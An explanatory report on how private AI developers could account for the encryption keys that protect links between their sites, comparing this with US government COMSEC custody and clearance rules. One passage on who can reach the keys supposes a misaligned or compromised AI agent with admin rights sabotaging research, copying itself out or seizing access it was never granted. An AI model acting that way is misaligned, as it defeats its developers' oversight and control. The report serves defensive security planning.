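# COMSEC custodians and key accounting at private AI developers

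## Which keys protect an AI developer's network and who can misuse them

Communications security, or COMSEC, is the US government's name for the measures that protect its communications, including the keys and devices that encrypt them. A key is a secret value, in practice a long random number, that an encryption device needs to work. Someone with a stolen copy may be able to read the messages or impersonate one of the parties, so the government tracks each key individually. It assigns the key to an administrative unit called a COMSEC account and makes one named person responsible for everything in the account. That person is called the custodian or, in current US rules, the COMSEC account manager. Two people together handle the most sensitive items, inspectors check the account's contents, and a custodian who sells a key can go to prison.

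Private AI developers now have a related problem, because their models cost a great deal to train and very little to copy. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The same study estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers most want to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Staff work on the models at several sites, and the company encrypts the lines between them. But the company's keys are not classified, its staff are commercial employees, and no government office keeps a second set of its key records.

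### What a network encryptor does

A network encryptor is a device at the edge of a site that encrypts all traffic to another site just before it leaves the building. Each link needs an encryptor at both ends, so that a matching device with the key can decrypt the traffic when it arrives. The sending device also attaches a short check value, computed with the key, to every packet, and the receiving device discards any packet whose check value is wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot read the traffic or insert their own.

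AI developers need these devices because they can rarely keep everything in one place. Data centers are built where there is land and power, and most researchers live somewhere else. In *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry group on AI security, Thiergart (2025) says that getting the engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard. The fiber between an office and a data center runs through ducts and exchanges that belong to other firms, and the developer cannot guard all of it. A tap does not need to stay in place for long. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but a line of 100 gigabits per second carries one terabyte in 80 seconds.

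### Keys that last an hour and keys that last for years

The key that actually scrambles the data, the traffic key, usually needs no human custodian at all. Modern encryptors compute a fresh one between themselves every hour or so and nobody ever sees it. The usual method is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both devices know a large prime number p and a base g, neither of them secret. One device picks a random number a and sends gᵃ mod p, which is the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each device then raises the number it received to the power of its own random number, and both arrive at gᵃᵇ mod p, from which they derive the traffic key. An eavesdropper sees the two numbers that crossed the line, but nobody has published a practical way to get from them to gᵃᵇ on today's computers, provided p is large enough. When the hour is up, the devices erase a, b and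 the traffic key and start again. (Most current equipment uses a version built on elliptic curves. The logic is the same.)

This exchange does not prove who is at the other end. An intruder on the line could run a separate exchange with each device, relay the messages and read them all. To prevent that, each encryptor signs its half of the exchange with a device private key, a secret that it may keep for a year or more. The other encryptor checks the signature against a certificate, a small file that ties the device's name to the public half of its key. It trusts the certificate because a certificate authority, the system that signs device credentials, has signed it with its own key, which often lasts for many years. Careful companies keep the authority's key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them.

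Some links use a pre-shared key instead of certificates. Engineers load the same secret into both devices from a file or memory stick, or type it in. Pre-shared keys are the closest thing on a company's network to the traditional keying material that government custodians look after, because they exist as objects that a person can carry, copy or lose.

### What a thief gets from each

A stolen pre-shared key can do the most lasting damage, though how much depends on how the devices use it. In MACsec, a common standard for encrypting links between network switches, one device typically generates the traffic keys and sends them to the other, encrypted under the pre-shared key. An adversary who has recorded the link for a year and then obtains that key can decrypt every traffic key in the recording, and so read the whole year's traffic. In other designs, the pre-shared key only proves identity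 and a Diffie–Hellman exchange produces the traffic keys, so a thief can impersonate a device but can't decrypt old recordings. A hybrid design mixes a pre-shared key into the result of the exchange to protect against future quantum computers, which could break Diffie–Hellman. Stealing that key doesn't let a thief decrypt traffic today, but it removes the protection against quantum computers.

A stolen device private key cannot be used to decrypt recorded traffic either, because the random numbers used to make the old traffic keys no longer exist. This property is called forward secrecy. A thief who can also get onto the line can impersonate that device to its partner. To intercept traffic between the two devices unnoticed, he would have to impersonate both, and he has the key to only one. The genuine device therefore loses its connection, and somebody may notice the outage.

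The authority key removes that difficulty. Its holder can sign a certificate for his own device under any name, and so impersonate both ends of any link whose devices trust that authority. He still cannot read past traffic, but he can read and alter current traffic, which matters to a developer that fears sabotage as well as theft. The false certificate will not match any that the company issued, but this exposes him only if somebody checks.

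If an authority key is stolen, the company can build a new authority and replace the certificates, which stops further harm. Replacing a stolen MACsec pre-shared key does not protect traffic the adversary has already recorded. An old copy that an engineer forgot to destroy stays dangerous for as long as the adversary keeps recordings of the traffic it protected, so destruction records matter most for these keys.

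A person can also misuse a key without stealing it. An administrator cannot extract the authority key from an HSM that works as designed, but may still be able to make the HSM sign a certificate for an unauthorized device. An intruder needs only one such certificate to get past that layer of encryption.

### The level of attacker to plan for

How much a company should worry about this depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, defines five security levels by the attackers each could hold off. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, and Level 2 against professionals who look for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand the ordinary operations of the leading state agencies, and Level 5, or SL5, could plausibly stop the top-priority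 operations of the most capable states.

In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with a few perhaps doing some of Level 4 and others well below. She said that this was her own estimate and that no company publishes the figure. The estimate is now well over a year old. She and Philip Reiner lead the SL5 Task Force, which is part of a nonprofit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the group's view that current best practice does not reach SL5 and, on the default path, probably will not before AI systems automate AI research.

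The Task Force published the first draft (version 0.1) of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). The draft describes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and use state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. No company is bound by the draft. Its acknowledgments include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and a deputy at Anthropic, with a warning that being thanked does not mean endorsement.

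The draft requires a company to place at least two encryptors in series at each connection between sites. They must come from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's firmware, hardware or key handling does not expose the traffic. The idea comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency responsible for protecting classified communications. NSA's *Capability Packages* page describes a design for carrying classified information between sites over an untrusted network through two nested, independent encryption tunnels.

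Each encryptor must also use a cryptographic module validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for such modules. (These levels are unrelated to RAND's.) Level 3 requires tamper-resistant hardware and a login for each operator, while Level 2 allows login by role, according to *FIPS 140-3 Standard Explained*, a guide from the vendor Digi. Individual logins matter for custody because a log entry that reads only "administrator" doesn't identify the person who acted.

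Buyers should check whether the encryptors on sale are certified. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of the list of modules under test, includes Senetas's CN Series encryptors, which Thales distributes, with a date of September 2025. Being on that list means that a module is being tested, not that it has a certificate.

Thiergart and colleagues add that Type 1 encryptors, which NSA certifies for classified traffic, may be preferable, but a developer would need the government's cooperation because only the government and its contractors can get them. They leave open whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is enough against the adversary they consider. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryptors in a row.

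Because of that doubt, the draft keeps the most valuable models off the links. The weights sit in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each inside a single building, and no network connects one enclave directly to another. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media. The links carry mostly research code, experiments and results. The link keys still matter, because algorithmic secrets can be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, and a bandwidth cap does not protect a secret that small. The links also join the sites into one network that is otherwise cut off from the outside world, and an intruder who can impersonate an encryptor at both layers is inside that network.

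The draft covers only measures with long lead times, and it has no control of its own for managing the encryptors' keys. Its one control on key storage concerns AI chips. A developer that follows the draft will own many good encryptors but will have to look elsewhere for rules about their keys.

### Five sites and 42 keys

The number of keys a developer must account for depends on its network layout. For example, a developer with five sites and a direct link between every pair has 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 links. Each link has two ends, and each end has two encryptors in series, so the company runs 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 devices, each with one private key. Each of the two encryption layers also has its own certificate authority with one key, because a shared authority would undo much of the independence that using a second manufacturer is meant to provide. The company's key register, which lists each key with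 its holder, location and status, therefore has 42 entries, made up of 40 device keys and 2 authority keys.

This count is for a network in which each encryptor serves only one link, there are no spares, and no link uses pre-shared keys. It excludes backup copies of the authority keys, administrators' passwords and the keys for any encrypted disks that travel between sites. If one encryptor per layer at each site served all four of that site's links, there would be 10 devices and 12 entries, but a single stolen device key would then affect four links. Adding a pre-shared key for each layer of each link to the original layout would add 20 entries, for a total of 62, and each of those keys would be stored in two devices. With ten sites instead of five, the original layout would have 45 links and 182 entries.

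Traffic keys are not on the list. If they change hourly, the 20 tunnels in the example (two for each link) perform 480 key exchanges a day, and no person needs to record them.

The 42 entries differ greatly in how much access they would give an attacker. To sit unnoticed in the middle of one link, an attacker needs four device keys, one for each end in each layer. The two authority keys would let him do the same on all ten links. A company with limited attention should focus mostly on those two keys and on the people who can make the HSMs use them.

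### Who can reach the keys

Network engineers are the first group to consider, since they install the encryptors, request their certificates and load any pre-shared keys. An engineer who can change a device's settings may not need a key to expose traffic, because many encryptors can be set to pass it unencrypted for fault-finding. Using encryptors from two manufacturers does not protect against an engineer who administers both.

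HSM administrators control the authority keys. They decide who may request a signature, and they make the backups the company needs to keep issuing certificates if an HSM breaks. An unauthorized person who restored a backup onto a second HSM could use it to issue certificates just as the company does with the original.

Cloud and data-center staff have physical access to the equipment. In a leased building, they work for another company, which did its own hiring. They can unplug an encryptor, swap it for another or connect a laptop to its maintenance port. Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to protect against this group, but it works better against someone opening the case than against someone with a valid login.

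Vendors write the firmware, sign the updates and sometimes log in remotely to fix faults. A vendor's employee can therefore change how a device generates or stores its keys without ever visiting the site. The rule of two suppliers helps here, because one corrupt vendor can reach only one layer.

AI agents are the newest group that could misuse these keys. Developers increasingly let AI systems run commands on their own infrastructure, and an agent with administrative rights over the encryptors or the certificate authority can do whatever a human administrator can, faster and at any hour. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, because such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. They argue that defenses against states overlap heavily with defenses against such models, and they offer no measures specific to AI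 in this version. The overlap is greater for encryption and physical barriers than for custody, which relies heavily on investigating and punishing people, methods that have little effect on software. An agent may also gain rights that nobody gave it, for example by exploiting a software flaw. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run.

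An adversary with a billion dollars can bribe or threaten a previously loyal administrator, or break into his laptop and use his login without his knowledge. The company cannot remove everyone's access, because somebody has to install the devices and sign the certificates. The US government has had the same problem for decades and built the COMSEC system around it, with cleared staff, accounts, inspections and criminal law. A private developer has to work out which parts of that system it can copy.

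## How a government COMSEC account works, and why a developer cannot open one for its own keys

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), usually called EKMS-1E, sets minimum rules for accounts in the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command. The government has been moving accounts to a newer system, the Key Management Infrastructure, and a U.S. Navy handbook for commanding officers refers those accounts to a separate supplement. A custodian today may therefore use different software and reports than in 2017. The roles and accounting principles predate both systems, and they are the parts a developer would want to copy.

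### The people in an account

A U.S. Navy COMSEC account has a six-digit number and belongs to a command, such as a ship or a base. The commanding officer is responsible for the account and appoints the custodian in writing. The custodian must be a member of the U.S. military or a government civil servant, and advises the commanding officer on keys and their records. The commanding officer also appoints at least one alternate, who takes over when the custodian is away. The alternate is as responsible as the custodian for running the account, and so has to know what is in the safe.

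Users work in groups called local elements. Most are work centers in the same organization as the account, such as a radio room, where each watch hands the keys to the next. Some issue keys onward, often to squadrons or mobile units, and must keep their own custody and destruction records. If a local element belongs to a different organization from the account, the two sign a letter of agreement setting out their responsibilities. A unit may draw its material from only one account, with exceptions for units on the move. This makes it harder for a key to go unrecorded between two accounts.

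The Navy lets a contractor's employee serve as a clerk or as a witness to routine tasks, under the custodian's supervision. But only custodians and alternates with formal training may use the workstation that generates keys and keeps the accounts.

This division of work separates the person who keeps the records from the person who uses the key. The custodian knows what the account holds but normally does not need to operate the encryption devices. Users operate the devices but cannot change the records of what they signed for. When something is missing, the signatures show who last held it.

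### One key from production to destruction

The Navy gives USKAT D 2333, edition BC, serial 18 as an example of a key's label. The short title, USKAT D 2333, identifies the type of material, the edition identifies a particular issue of it, and the serial number identifies the individual copy. This copy might be a canister of paper tape, with a separate segment for each period of use.

The United States National Distribution Authority, an office at NSA, produces the canister and transfers it to the account. The sender lists it in a transfer report, usually on Standard Form 153 (SF-153), which the government uses for several kinds of COMSEC accounting report. The Navy has separate rules for wrapping such packages, for couriers and for carrying them on commercial aircraft.

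When the package arrives, the custodian checks it against the transfer report, signs for it and returns the receipt. The signature transfers responsibility for the canister from the sender to the account, and the central office of record updates its own books to match. For Navy accounts, the Naval Communications Security Material System runs that office. The custodian then enters the canister in the account's records and locks it up. For the most sensitive keys, the two-person rule applies from this point on.

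An operator who needs the key signs a local custody document and takes the canister. The central office does not need to know which operator has it, because the account as a whole remains responsible for it. The U.S. Navy calls this centralized and local accounting with decentralized custody. The custodian must be able to say where the canister is at any time, and the operator must be able to produce it.

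The custodian periodically takes an inventory, checking every item, including those out with users, and reports the result to the central office, which reconciles it with its own books. Teams from the central office also audit the account. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-3E* (2017) gives the guidance for these audits.

Each key has a controlling authority, the office that decides when its holders must stop using it. Keys can be replaced on a regular schedule, at irregular times or as an emergency measure after a suspected theft. Two people then destroy the old segments and sign the destruction record. If the central office tracks the item, the custodian reports the destruction so the office can take the item off its books. Anyone who finds a segment missing has to report it immediately so the controlling authority can decide whether to treat the key as compromised.

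Custodians sometimes find an item that is not charged to the account. The Navy uses a possession report to bring such an item into the records. A developer should have something similar, because an engineer who finds an old memory stick with a pre-shared key on it may be tempted to throw it away and say nothing if there is no easy way to hand it in.

### Accounting codes

Tracking every item centrally would take a lot of work, so the government assigns each one an accountability legend (AL) code, which sets the minimum level of accounting. The Navy's manual lists five codes.

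| AL code | Type of material | Who tracks it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office of record, from production to destruction | By serial number |
| 2 | Physical | Central office of record, from production to destruction | By quantity |
| 4 | Physical | The account, once it has reported receipt to the central office | By quantity |
| 6 | Electronic | Central office of record, from production to destruction | As electronic key |
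| 7 | Electronic | The facility that generated it | As electronic key |

An item's AL code is independent of its classification. Both Top Secret and unclassified material may have AL code 1. Classification determines who may see an item and what kind of safe it needs, while the code determines who counts it and how. A developer could usefully adopt this distinction, because the keys whose theft would do the most damage are not always the hardest to track.

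A physical key becomes an electronic one when a custodian loads it into the account's workstation, and its code changes from 1 to 6 or from 4 to 7. Loading a key to send it outside the command counts as copying it, so the custodian first needs the controlling authority's approval.

Most electronic keys are not tracked by serial number. In the Navy's system, an electronic key has its own accounting number only if its designation is "copy none, move once". Other electronic keys can carry the number zero, so the records show that an account holds a certain key but do not distinguish between copies. Each workstation signs its messages with a key generated for that purpose, so an outsider can't easily send a false destruction report.

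The keys of the five-site developer described earlier would mostly resemble code 7. The 40 device keys are generated inside the encryptors and the two authority keys inside HSMs, all under the company's control, so no outside office would know they exist. The authority keys should be accounted for in a way closer to code 6, but that requires someone outside the team that runs them to keep a second record.

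### What a second set of books can catch

The central office keeps its own records, which makes a missing item hard to hide. If a custodian sells a numbered canister and deletes it from the account's records, the central office still has it charged to the account and will ask for it at the next inventory. To hide the sale, the custodian would have to forge a receipt from another account or a destruction record, and a destruction record normally needs another person's signature.

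Copying is harder to detect. If a custodian photographs a key and puts it back, both sets of books remain correct, because the inventory still balances and the destruction report is true. To guard against copying, the government relies on other measures, such as two-person handling, investigation of the people involved and the threat of prison. For electronic keys, it also relies on devices that do not release a key in readable form.

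Most of a developer's risk is of this second kind, because its keys are nearly all files or values inside devices, which a thief could copy or use without removing anything. A private register cannot show that nobody has copied a key, but it can still show that a device key belongs to an encryptor the company scrapped last year, or that a backup of an authority key has no known holder. Unauthorized signatures are easier to find, since a company can compare the HSM's log with its list of approved certificates, as long as administrators cannot edit the log.

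### When a company can have an account

Companies do hold COMSEC accounts, and their custodians are ordinary employees. The rules are in 32 CFR 117.21, the COMSEC section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which covers companies with access to classified information. The section's text as of July 17, 2026 matches the printed edition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022), so no amendment up to that date had opened accounts to companies that want to protect only their own secrets.

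The section applies to a contractor that needs COMSEC systems to perform a contract, that installs, maintains or operates COMSEC equipment for the government, or that does research, development or production work on COMSEC systems. "Contractor" here means an organization found eligible for access to classified information by the Department of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

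A company can get a COMSEC account only after a government contracting officer tells it that its contract requires one. The company then sends its security agency the names of the employees who will serve as custodian and alternate, both of whom must be US citizens. The agency forwards these names to the central office of record, along with the name of the company's facility security officer (the employee in charge of its classified work). It attaches the contract's security specification, normally Defense Department form DD 254, as evidence that the contract requires an account. The central office then opens the account. One person can run two accounts only if the central office for each agrees.

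The facility security officer, the custodian and the alternate all need final clearances at the level of the material before the account can open. For operational Top Secret keys, the custodian and alternate need final Top Secret clearances based on a current investigation. That last requirement does not apply to companies that use only data transfer devices and seed key, a starter key that a device exchanges for its working key. An interim Top Secret clearance is enough for COMSEC information at the Secret and Confidential levels.

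An employee who needs access to classified cryptographic information must meet further conditions. He must be a US citizen with a final clearance, receive a briefing that covers the criminal penalties for disclosure, and sign the first part of a Defense Department form, the SD 572. If the head of the government department requires it, he also acknowledges that he may have to take a counterintelligence polygraph. He must sign the second part of the form within 90 days of no longer needing access, and the company keeps the form for at least five years.

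A developer could find employees who meet all of those conditions. The main obstacle is that the employee must also need the information to perform duties "for, or on behalf of, the USG" (the US government). An engineer who guards the link between his employer's office and its data center is working for his employer, even if he has a clearance, and regardless of his seniority or the value of the traffic.

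The definitions lead to the same result. The Code of Federal Regulations defines COMSEC as protecting information derived from US government telecommunications relating to national security. The CRYPTO marking, which identifies an item as a sensitive key, is for keys that protect classified or sensitive information that comes from the government. Model weights that a company trained for itself are normally neither kind of information. They also fall outside controlled unclassified information, the government's category below classified, which excludes information that a private organization holds in its own systems and did not receive from an agency or create for one.

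### Facility clearance and foreign owners

The company itself also needs an entity eligibility determination, commonly called a facility clearance. A company cannot sponsor itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to show that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of work. A developer that only wants better security for its own network has no such work.

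The government also examines whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. The company has to disclose its foreign ties, including shareholdings, debts and directors. A foreign stake does not automatically rule out a clearance, but the government may demand changes first. If the stake is small and carries no board seat, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign investor has a board seat, the company may have to sign a security control agreement. An investor with effective control may have to accept a special security agreement, which limits its role in running the business, or hand its votes to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement or a voting trust.

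The government treats COMSEC more strictly than most classified information. A company under a special security agreement may also need a national interest determination, a government finding that giving it access to COMSEC serves the national interest. Companies with owners from certain allied countries can be exempt.

These rules matter for AI developers because some of the very large sums these companies have raised came from foreign investors, including sovereign funds. The effect depends on the size of an investor's stake, its voting rights and its board seats. A minority investor with no say in management is much easier to accommodate than one that can veto decisions.

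### An account under a classified contract

A developer that takes on classified government work may well have a COMSEC account, with a trained custodian, government keys and perhaps Type 1 encryptors on the link that carries the work. The custodian's experience of running the account would also be useful for the company's own network.

The account would still exist to support the contract. The government issues the keys to protect that work, and the people who handle them have access for that purpose, so the company could not decide on its own to use the same keys for weights moving between its commercial data centers. Getting the encryptors separately would not help much. Without keys, an encryptor of this kind is often a controlled cryptographic item, which is unclassified but still subject to government control. It cannot encrypt traffic without compatible keys, and a company without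 an account has no way to receive them.

Running the company's main network this way would also be awkward, even if the government agreed. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids contractors' employees to store classified information abroad anywhere the US government does not control, so a developer could not keep classified keys in an ordinary London office. Government representatives decide when a contractor destroys accountable material, and subcontracts that disclose classified COMSEC information need the government's written approval. The approval requirement could affect a data-center landlord or an outside maintenance firm if its staff needed such information.

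The government could still supply a developer with keys and equipment if it signed a contract under which the developer protects certain weights on the government's behalf. The engineers guarding the links would then be performing duties for the government, which would remove the main obstacle in the present rule. That decision would be as much political as technical, and the company would have to accept clearances, citizenship requirements and government inspectors in a part of its business that it now runs alone.

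Clearances for individual employees are easier to arrange, but they would not give the company an account or any keys. The regulation allows agencies to give particular people access outside the contractor program, and the Department of Homeland Security can clear private-sector staff so that it can share classified information about cyber threats. A developer's head of security might learn this way who is trying to break in.

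### NSA's program for commercial products

NSA also protects classified traffic through its Commercial Solutions for Classified program (CSfC), which layers commercial products that a developer can buy. According to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, these solutions can be installed in months instead of years. The two nested tunnels mentioned earlier come from one of the program's designs. According to NSA, national policy since 2013 has preferred layered commercial products for protecting information on the government's most sensitive systems.

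The program exists to protect National Security Systems, though the products may be commercial. US law defines these as certain systems that a federal agency uses, or that a contractor or another organization operates on its behalf. They include systems for intelligence, military command and classified information. A customer must register its solution before using it to protect such a system. Under NSA's *Solution Registration*, NSA then acknowledges that the solution complies with the published design. NSA encourages customers to hire an approved integrator, a firm that can design, test and document the solution.

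Custody becomes an issue with the certificate authorities. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy for national security systems, covers a government-wide set of these authorities in its *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy*. Federal departments and agencies must use them for their classified networks up to Secret. Where a customer runs its own authorities, NSA's designs have required the administrators to hold clearances for the data that the solution protects.

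A developer can follow the same design without registering anything. The five-site network described earlier already has two manufacturers and a separate authority for each layer, and the company can put different people in charge of each authority. But a private network built this way gets no acknowledgment from NSA, and its authorities are not part of the government's system. The company would have to decide for itself whether its administrators are trustworthy.

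This is the most encouraging of the government's arrangements for a private developer, because it shows that commercial encryption can be good enough for some classified traffic. But copying only the equipment would be a mistake, because NSA relies on cleared people and its own review of the design as well as on the two layers of encryption.

### A private copy

A developer can still build its own version by naming a custodian and an alternate, giving every key an identifier, taking signatures, running inventories and having two people witness each destruction. Nothing in 32 CFR 117.21 prevents a company from doing this for keys the government did not supply. The Navy's 2017 manual is a detailed starting point, although the central office that opens an industrial account provides its operating procedures.

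Some of the Navy's rules, such as those for passing canisters between ships, would be of little use to most developers. A register of 42 keys does not need five accounting codes either. It would probably be enough to separate keys that need a second, independent record from keys that do not. Companies should also avoid putting the word CRYPTO on their own memory sticks, because a courier or police officer might mistake them for government property.

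A private developer's version of a COMSEC account has no central office of record. Under an archived CNSS policy, federal agencies must put all the keying material they hold into a COMSEC Material Control System, and NSA's director sets minimum standards for central offices. A company can pay an auditor or give another department a copy of the register, but neither has a central office's standing. The chief executive can dismiss the auditor or overrule the department, whereas a government custodian's superior cannot dismiss the central office for asking about a missing key.

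A private custodian is also an ordinary employee who may leave for a competitor at short notice. The company can check his references and sue him for breach of contract, but even if it copies the government's paperwork, it cannot give him a security clearance or bring criminal charges itself.

The table below separates the procedures, which a developer can adopt tomorrow, from the powers that it would have to replace with something else.

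| Element of the government system | Procedure or state power | What a developer can do for its own keys |
|---|---|---|
| Written appointment of custodian and alternate | Procedure | Copy it |
| Receipts, serial numbers and signatures | Procedure | Copy them, with identifiers for keys that exist only in devices |
| Accounting codes | Procedure | Use a simpler version |
| Inventory and witnessed destruction | Procedure | Copy them, but they will not reveal a secret copy |
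| Two-person handling | Procedure | Copy it, with technical controls for HSMs |
| Central office's separate books | Procedure, backed by state authority | Ask an outside firm or independent team to keep a second record |
| Opening or refusing an account | State power | No equivalent |
| Personnel clearance | State power | Private vetting, with fewer sources of information |
| Facility clearance and limits on foreign owners | State power | Voluntary limits on investors' access and votes |
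| Type 1 encryptors and government keys | State power | Two layers of commercial encryptors and company keys |
| NSA registration of a commercial solution | State power | Follow the design and hire an outside reviewer |
| Government audits | State power | Audits by contract |
| Criminal penalties for disclosing COMSEC information | State power | Employment contracts, lawsuits and general criminal law |

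## Vetting key custodians without government clearances

A security clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may access classified information. A developer generally cannot get clearances for the people who guard its own keys, so it has to vet them itself. It can copy some of what federal investigators do, but other steps depend on records that only the government can see, and a few would be illegal for a private employer.

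### What a Top Secret investigation covers

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how a person gets a Top Secret clearance, the highest of the three levels. An agency or a cleared contractor offers the applicant a job and sponsors him. He gives his fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which the government began replacing in early 2026. The form covers his homes, jobs and schools over the past ten years, as well as relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental-health history. Deliberately lying on it is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishable by up to five years in prison.

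An investigator then checks the answers against records and interviews the applicant and people who know him. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 percent of these investigations. It normally sends the file to an adjudicator, a trained official in the sponsoring agency, who decides the outcome under national guidelines known as SEAD 4. The 13 guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt and past handling of protected information. Agencies can weigh the same problem differently, and some also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. A rejected applicant may have a right to appeal.

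| Subject | Government investigator | Private employer in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fingerprints, documents and federal records | Documents and a meeting in person |
| Criminal record | FBI and other law-enforcement files | Court records, usually through a screening firm |
| Money | Credit reports, and the reports banks file on suspicious transactions | Credit reports, where state law allows |
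| Foreign travel | The questionnaire and government travel data | What the person discloses |
| Foreign intelligence ties | Counterintelligence and terrorism files | Public sources and commercial databases |
| Lies by the applicant | Federal crime | Usually grounds for dismissal only |

The checks available to a private company work fairly well against an ordinary thief, because they normally turn up a criminal record or heavy debts. But a foreign agent is likely to have neither, and the company cannot search the files most likely to expose him.

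These investigations are slow. High tier cases took an average of 220 days from start to finish in July to September 2025, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting. The goal is 75 days. The investigation took 168 days and the decision another 40. The High tier combines Top Secret cases with certain unclassified jobs, according to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*, so the average is not for Top Secret alone.

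In the following quarter, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took 50 fewer days, a 32 percent drop, which implies a fall from about 156 days to about 106. These figures are approximate at best, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent.

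A developer cannot pay to shorten the wait or avoid needing a sponsor. DCSA bills government agencies for investigations, including those of contractors' employees, and does not sell them to companies.

Agencies often let people start work after a preliminary check, which saved an average of 132 days per case in 2025. This would be a poor rule to copy for the authority keys, because it could give an impostor access before the company finishes vetting him. A company that may need a custodian quickly would do better to vet the alternate well in advance.

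### What continuous vetting adds

Cleared people used to go five to ten years between investigations. The government now enrolls them in continuous vetting, an automated system that keeps checking them after they are cleared. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of data it checks: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and agency-specific information. Cleared people also update their questionnaires every five years and must report certain changes in their lives and worrying behavior by colleagues.

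The Performance Accountability Council reports about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or roughly 4.5 a year. DCSA estimates that the system finds problems among people in high-risk positions an average of three years earlier than the old reinvestigations did. Neither figure shows how many alerts concerned espionage. Most of them probably concerned debts and arrests.

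A developer can buy a more limited version of the government's continuous vetting. Screening firms will monitor court and credit records and alert the client when something changes. But they do not have access to banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which are confidential by law, or to the government's travel and terrorism data.

### The SL5 Task Force's five levels

The SL5 Task Force's private substitute for government clearances is a set of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Under the March 2026 draft, a company assigns each position a level based on its access to the most valuable models and security-critical infrastructure, and reviews the assignment each year. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for custodians of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions and the criteria for accepting or rejecting people to a separate framework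 document from November 2025.

Everyone fills in a disclosure packet that the draft calls a "Private SF-86". It follows the government form, but the company checks the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, interviewers also question the person and their references. The company rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises a concern.

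Higher levels carry more obligations. People at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. SenL-3 adds limits on second jobs and a duty to report foreign contacts, and SenL-4 requires notice of travel as well. SenL-5 adds special custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving the company and the closest monitoring. Only SenL-5 holders may enter the most secure areas without an escort.

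The draft does not give a level for someone who looks after network-encryptor keys. SenL-5 seems right for the HSM administrators, since they control the authority keys. SenL-4 may be enough for an engineer who can change only one manufacturer's encryptors at one site. If each of the two authorities in the five-site example has its own custodian, alternate and two HSM administrators, eight people need SenL-5 vetting. Rescreening them every 13 months means about seven cases a year.

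One experienced investigator could handle seven cases a year. Most counterintelligence salaries at AI and technology firms run from $200,000 to about $500,000, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, so the investigator would be a small expense for a frontier developer. Most of the screening is at the lowest level, SenL-1, where a company with 5,000 employees would rescreen more than 3,300 of them a year. A developer short of money or patience would do better to vet the eight thoroughly than to rescreen everyone at SenL-1.

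Asking everyone to fill out the full packet also creates a set of records worth stealing. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, and US officials blamed China. A developer's records of its employees' debts, foreign relatives and past drug use would be similarly useful to a foreign intelligence recruiter. It would be safer to collect the full packet only from people who work near the keys and the weights, store it off the main network and delete it when they leave, unless the law requires the company to keep it longer.

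A private vetting process also needs someone to decide whether to approve each candidate. In a government case, the adjudicator takes no part in the investigation and has no deadline that depends on the candidate. In a company, the executive who wants to hire the engineer may outrank the person who read the file. A developer could give the decision to a small panel from security, legal and human resources, require written reasons and let only the board overrule a refusal. The panel would still be less independent than an outside official, because the company employs all its members.

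### The June 2026 revision

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* page, as revised in June 2026, describes two paths instead of one. The first is a formal partnership with the government, using its existing investigators and adjudicators, which gives "the strongest assurance" but may need new legal authority. The second is the SenL framework, which a company can follow on its own. The revision removed the phrase "Private SF-86" and the sentence about interviews. It kept the rescreening intervals, except that government rules would apply under a partnership.

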